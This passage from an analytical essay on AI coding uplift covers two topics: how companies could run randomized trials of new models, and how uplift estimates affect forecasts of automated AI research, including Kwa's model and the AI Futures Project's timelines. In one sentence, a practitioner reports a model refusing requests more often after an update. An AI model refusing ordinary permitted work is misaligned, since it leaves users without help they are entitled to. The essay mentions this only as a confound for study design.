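A large company could produce such data when it introduces a new model. Suppose 40 teams of eight people each work for twelve two-week periods, six with the new model and six with the previous one, in random order. This would give 40 small trials, each with its own estimate of the new model's effect on each proxy and on value.

Randomizing individuals would give more precise results, but teammates share code, prompts and advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes 33 guidelines for uplift trials. It advises researchers to choose the unit of randomization according to how participants influence one another. It also advises them to fix the model's version for the length of the study, because otherwise the treatment can change without anyone noticing. One of the 16 practitioners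 interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that a model refused requests more often after an update.

The company would log tokens, lines, commits, pull requests and AI's share of the code, poll the staff, and estimate time savings from transcripts. It would also need a rating of value that doesn't depend on any of these. At the end of each fortnight, two managers from other teams could inspect what the team finished and say how much ordinary work they would have traded for it. Participants will always know which model they have, but removing dates and traces of the model from the work could hide this from the managers. The managers should inspect the work itself, since a team could use AI to write a persuasive summary of a mediocre fortnight. Lijo similarly recommends a blind audit of finished work in both conditions. A second rating six months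 later would help identify work that went unused, such as dashboards nobody opened.

Ratings like these are noisy. If a team's rated value varies by 20% from one fortnight to the next for reasons unrelated to AI, the standard error of its estimated effect is 20% × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 11.5%. If the true effects differ between teams with a standard deviation of 10%, more than half of the observed variation between teams is due to chance. If the effects on a proxy had a true correlation of 0.9 with the effects on value, the observed correlation would be about 0.59, even if the proxy were measured perfectly. Reducing chance to a fifth of the variation would take 32 fortnights on each model, nearly two and a half years in total, and newer models would have replaced both by then.

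Chance can also make a proxy look better than it is. A team that happens to have a good fortnight will make more commits and earn a higher rating, whichever AI model it was using. The analysis therefore has to separate variation within teams from variation in the AI model's effects, as the two-level statistical model of Buyse and colleagues does. More teams would help, so several companies might have to pool their results.

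The study's most useful result would be a surrogate threshold effect for each proxy, meaning the smallest rise in the proxy at which a company could confidently expect a gain in value. Suppose the fitted line predicts a change in value of −2% plus a quarter of the percentage rise in pull requests, give or take ten percentage points. Pull requests would then have to rise by 48% to reach the threshold (−2 + 0.25 × 48 − 10 = 0). If the slope for lines of code were 0.03, with the same intercept and margin, lines would have to rise by 400%. A forecaster could compare each threshold with the figures companies publish.

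Researchers should decide on the analysis before they see the data, because the more proxies a study tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by chance. With 20 unrelated proxies, the probability that at least one does so at the usual 5% threshold is 64%. Kelly and colleagues set a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would reduce that probability to about 10%. At 80% power, the stricter threshold requires about 70% more data.

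### Shared reviewers, refusals and postponed work

Teams also affect one another. If teams with the new model send more code to a shared pool of reviewers, the other teams wait longer. Suppose the new model raises output by 20% in the teams that have it, and the longer queue lowers everyone else's by 5%. Comparing the two groups gives a ratio of 1.2/0.95, or an apparent gain of 26%. This is more than the company will gain when everyone has the model, because the queue will be longer still. *Vibe Coding* cites vendor data on 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. If teams share reviewers, a study should therefore switch them to the new model at the same time, and include the reviewers' hours in the labor needed to produce the code.

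Some participants will use AI when they aren't supposed to. METR's screen recordings show AI use in 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden, which is too little to matter much, but the temptation grows as models improve. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested monitoring the comparison group and letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they broke the rules.

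Comparing two models, as METR's pilot did, means nobody has to work without AI, but it doesn't measure the uplift over having no AI. To estimate that, the company could ask people what bonus they would need to give up AI for two weeks, then randomly select some of those whose bonus it can afford and pay them to work without AI. If the people who ask for the largest bonuses are also the ones AI helps most, researchers would learn which way refusals bias the result, and roughly by how much.

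A company can see all of its teams' work, so developers couldn't hide their favourite tasks from the study, but they could postpone them. If a team moves a tenth of its work from fortnights with the old model to fortnights with the new one, its output is 0.9 times its usual level with the old model and 1.1 times with the new one. The new model would seem to have an uplift of 1.22 even if it made no difference. Announcing each switch only on the day, or using longer blocks of time, would make it harder to postpone tasks.

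### When staff learn to inflate the proxy

A proxy that a study has validated can stop being valid if the company then rewards people for it. The comparison between two models is distorted when the better model also makes the proxy easier to inflate. Inflation that is equally easy with both models cancels out. Suppose a new model raises pull requests by 30% without any inflation. A bonus for pull requests then leads teams to inflate their counts by 10% with the old model and by 40% with the new one, which can split and submit changes without effort. The measured rise becomes 1.3 × 1.4/1.1, or about 1.65x, and the increase beyond 1.3x adds no value.

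The study should therefore randomize the incentive too. The company could tell half the teams that managers will see their counts and the other half that only researchers will, then compare the threshold effects. A proxy that works only in the second group is useful for research but would stop working if managers used it as a target. This also matters for forecasters, who mostly get their figures from companies whose employees know what management is counting.

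He and colleagues checked whether pull request counts were inflated at the firm that had publicly set out to double them. If developers had simply responded to pressure, everyone's output should have jumped soon after the announcement. The change at that date was only about 9%. Most of the gain began when each developer started using AI, and output doubled only after about nine months of use. This timing and the growth in pull request size both suggest that the gain was not just inflation, but the researchers acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the extra code accomplished, which a blinded rating would have done.

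### The cost, and the next model

A trial that pays outside developers would be expensive to repeat. Lijo calculates that METR's early 2025 design could reliably detect effects of about 25%, but that detecting a 10% effect would take around 1,350 tasks. At two hours a task and METR's rate of $150 an hour, the developers' time would cost about $400,000. Twenty such trials, enough for the interval of 0.55 to 0.92, would cost about $8 million.

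A company that randomizes its own rollout already pays its staff, but if two managers each spend an hour rating every team's fortnight, the ratings take 960 hours. Delaying the new model loses more work than that. If the model raises value by 10%, keeping 320 people on the old one for half of a 24-week study forfeits about 380 weeks of one person's work. This loss grows with the uplift, so companies have the least reason to run the study when the uplift is large, which is when forecasters most need it. However, some delay may be unavoidable. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often introduce a technology in phases because they can't give it to everyone at once, and that randomizing the order would add little expense.

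Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment, so outsiders would also need a reason to believe the results. Kelly and colleagues distinguish between disclosing what a study did, sharing its data and code, and having an independent party verify both. An auditor could receive the analysis plan before the rollout and later run the code on the company's records, while the public sees only the fitted lines and their margins of error.

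The company would then repeat the study with each new model. Before the ratings for a release arrive, the researchers would use the line from earlier releases to predict the new model's effect on value from its effect on the proxies. Suppose pull requests rise by 60% and the line above predicts a gain of 13%, give or take ten points. If the raters find no gain, the relationship has probably changed with the model, and the older studies are no longer a safe basis for a forecast. One correct prediction would be weak evidence for a proxy because the margin is so wide, but correct predictions across several generations of models would be much stronger evidence. No measure of AI uplift has yet been tested this way.

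## What an error in a proxy does to an automation forecast

Forecasters can't wait for a validated measure of uplift, so they use unvalidated ones. In forecasts of automated AI research, an uplift estimate affects both how fast research seems to be moving today and how much of the work seems to be left for AI to take over. If the estimate is too high, both effects make the predicted date of automation too early.

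### Kwa's model

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa built a model with eight parameters to predict when AI will automate 99% of AI research. METR (2026) published it as a research note. It has two main equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here S is the efficiency of AI software, S′ is how fast it improves, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so AI multiplies their effort by an uplift of 1/(1 − f). The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

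In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Automation moves up this curve as effective compute, C × S, grows. AI can do half the tasks when effective compute reaches E, and v sets how steep the curve is. If U is the uplift, the equation rearranges to

U − 1 = (C × S / E)^v.

The gain from AI, U − 1, therefore grows by a fixed factor each time effective compute doubles. Automating 99% of the work corresponds to an uplift of 100.

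Kwa describes his inputs as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other forecasting models and from asking people. He assumed AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, an uplift of 1.33 to 2. He also assumed software was becoming five times as efficient each year, and that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, in line with Epoch AI's estimates. The median forecast was 99% automation in 2032. METR's *Notes*, which run to mid-November 2026, list no later version.

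By a rough calculation, Kwa's whole range of uncertainty about the starting uplift, from 1.33 to 2, changes the time to reach an uplift of 100 by little more than a year. At his rates for early 2026, effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). If that rate held and 1/v were in the middle of his range, uplift would take 6.3 years to reach 100 from 1.33, and 5.1 years from 2.

The steepness of the curve affects the forecast more. Starting from an uplift of 1.6, the same calculation gives 3.0 years at one end of Kwa's range for 1/v and 8.4 at the other. This fits his sensitivity analysis, in which v and β moved the date most. To estimate v, he suggests, among other things, running several uplift studies over time.

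### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has a more detailed model, with 33 parameters by Kwa's count. One of the model's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model forecast when this milestone would arrive using METR's time horizon, a benchmark measure of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with about a 50% success rate.

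*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives, and gave uplift the most weight. It also described a simpler version with three inputs, which Daniel Kokotajlo estimated as a current uplift of 2, a gain (uplift minus 1) that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

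All three inputs involve judgement. For the current uplift, Kokotajlo weighed METR's late-2025 trial, a staff survey at Anthropic that gave 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The doubling time began with staff surveys, and he lengthened it because colleagues he respects thought uplift was growing more slowly. The 20 is an adjustment to the full model's figure of 32. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

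| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the result for new developers in METR's late-2025 trial, as roughly a lower bound. Using 1.04 instead of 2 delays the forecast by about two years, and so does doubling the doubling time. After other adjustments, Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, although the three share a model and most of their evidence.

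AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The biggest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived a research acceleration of 1.7 from that assessment. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that acceleration by November.

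All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would choose, working alone, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. When they kept only the model runs that matched an acceleration of 1.7, the median date was February 2027. Extrapolating self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. The group says METR's report influenced it more than any other source, so its forecast now depends heavily on a figure whose supporting evidence Anthropic mostly redacted.

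### From researcher uplift to progress

A forecaster who has only an estimate of researcher uplift needs to convert it into research acceleration. Kwa attributes a simple rule to Greenblatt:

research acceleration = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Computing power here means the amount available for research relative to what the company would have had without AI. If AI hasn't changed that amount, the second term is 1. Labour would then have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress.

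Suppose automating AI research would take another six years at the pace of progress before AI helped. The table shows how long it would take at three levels of uplift. The lowest is close to Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic in spring 2026, the middle one (2.8) is Kwa's estimate from the amount of code, and the highest (12) is the average from the October staff polls.

| Researcher uplift | Research acceleration | Years needed | Years if the labour exponent is 0.3 | Years if it is 0.7 |
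|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The exponents are rough. Cotra's calculation effectively uses a labour exponent of 0.5. Kwa's February model gives labour 12% to 35% of the combined weight, but it treats uplift as adding workers, while Greenblatt's rule treats it as making them faster. If quadrupling a team's size achieves only as much as doubling its speed, the exponent for speed is twice the exponent for size, and Kwa's range becomes about 0.2 to 0.7, which includes both Cotra's and Greenblatt's figures. The choice of exponent barely matters at an uplift of 1.5, but at 12 it changes the answer from about one year to nearly three.

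The rule's scope is also unclear. Kwa applies it to AI research as a whole, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies it only to software progress, which leaves out the contribution of training compute. On Tadepalli's narrower reading, if software supplies between half and two-thirds of normal progress, as Cotra's figures imply, the three waits become about 5.2, 4.2 and 2.2 years. *My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar reduction. It estimates that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering makes overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, whereas Greenblatt's rule alone would give 1.3.

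AI can also change how much computing power researchers have. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. If labour productivity and computing power both double, the pace of progress doubles, but the labour uplift alone would have multiplied it by only 2^0.55, or 1.46. If only the labour effect counts as research acceleration, AI explains 46% of the increase in pace. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share at Anthropic below half, whereas METR puts it at 80%.

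If the company bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it more useful, one could credit AI with the whole doubling. But a forecaster would still need to know how much of it came from the added computing power, because progress would slow if the company could no longer buy more.

### If uplift keeps growing

The table assumes that uplift stays the same for years, which is unlikely while models are improving. Suppose instead that it doubles every year from a starting level U. Measured in years at the old pace, progress after t years is then

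U^0.55 × (2^(0.55t) − 1) / (0.55 × ln 2).

If uplift doubles every year, six years of progress would take 2.7 years from a starting uplift of 1.5, 2.2 years from 2.8 and 1.2 years from 12. The gap between the lowest and highest starting points is 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years if uplift stays constant. An uplift of 1.5 that doubles every year also produces six years of progress sooner than a constant uplift of 2.8. A forecaster with a limited research budget might therefore learn more by measuring how fast uplift is growing than by measuring its current level precisely.

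These times are probably too short, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Growth may also be faster or slower than this. In Kokotajlo's simple version, uplift would rise from 2 to more than 6 in the first year.

### Forecasts that were too fast or too slow

If the true uplift is 2.8 and stays there, automation will take 3.4 years. A forecaster who believes the staff polls will expect it in 1.5 years, almost two years too early. One who ignores every proxy and assumes no uplift will expect it in six years. Extending the slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial to later models produces an even larger error. An uplift of 0.84 gives a research acceleration of 0.91, so six years of progress would take 6.6 years, and the forecast would be more than three years too late.

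Past forecasts have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. With more data, they later raised this to about 75%. They had overestimated uplift in particular, and have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed smaller speedups before that point. Less than a year later, the group's forecasts had returned to 2027.

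Other forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR soon estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), although the 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

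Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that fully automating AI research before 2028 would usually require a breakthrough that departed from the existing trend. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revised that outlook after several models in a row exceeded expectations.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. This is a good reason not to dismiss evidence of rapid progress, but it doesn't validate self-reported uplift. People can underestimate how quickly models will improve and still overestimate how much current models help them. Earlier that year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that Anthropic's staff were four times as productive, but still regarded the growth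 in their reported uplift as rapid.

### How to use a proxy that nobody has validated

A forecaster should start with a wide range for uplift and run the forecast across all of it. Averaging the uplift first is misleading. If 1.5 and 12 are equally likely, their average is 6.75, which gives a wait of 2.1 years. But an uplift of 1.5 gives a wait of 4.8 years and an uplift of 12 gives a wait of 1.5 years, for an average wait of 3.2 years. Publishing both waits would be more honest than publishing either average, because nothing in this example suggests the truth lies in the middle.

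Combining proxies narrows the range of a forecast only if their errors differ. Suppose three proxies could each be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. If their errors are independent, their average (on a logarithmic scale) could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 1.9, so the extra proxies hardly help. Staff polls and counts of code probably have correlated errors, since people who build many dashboards with AI will write more code and feel more productive. Comparing a poll with a capability index or a randomized trial is more useful than comparing it with a count of code.

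In August, the AI Futures Project's three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizon, gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its choices. The methods also share a model of how fast capabilities will grow. A commenter on the project's post adds that revenue can keep rising through adoption and financing even if capabilities stop improving.

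Changes over time can be more reliable than levels, but only if the bias multiplies the gain (uplift minus 1) by a similar factor each time. The AI Futures Project compared two Anthropic surveys, seven months apart, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. The gain rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this estimate to 3.5 months because the later model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. It argued that staff probably exaggerate, but that this has little effect on the doubling time unless the exaggeration has been increasing.

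That is true if people inflate the *gain* by a constant factor, since halving both gains still leaves a 12-fold rise. But if they inflate the whole ratio by a factor of 1.2, the true figures are 1.04 and 3.33, and the gain has risen 56-fold. With the 1.5-fold overstatement from METR's early-2025 trial, the first figure becomes 0.83, which is a slowdown, so the gain has no doubling time. The surveys also differ in that the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean. Repeated trials that compare each new model with the last on the same tasks would avoid most of these problems.

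Forecasters should also say in advance what result would change their minds. In Kokotajlo's simple version, uplift rises from 2 in August 2026 to 6.3 a year later, so developers using the newer models should be about three times as fast as those using the older ones. If a trial on representative coding tasks found them only 1.3 times as fast, uplift would be 2.6 and the doubling time nearly 18 months. The same extrapolation would then put the Automated Coder in late 2032 instead of May 2028.

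A large uplift may also be poor evidence that AI can work without people. A commenter on the August update objected that no speedup for programmers, however large, shows what AI would achieve without programmers. The AI Futures Project replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift indicates how close AI is to doing all the coding. That seems reasonable as long as the remaining tasks aren't much harder than the earlier ones. The commenter suggested checking whether small companies that ship software are managing with less experienced coders, which would be more direct evidence of autonomy.

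METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* shows how forecasters can agree in advance on which result would be informative. In a 2025 pilot, eight experts on AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029, while ten superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave 8%. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, and the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people on a benchmark of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027.
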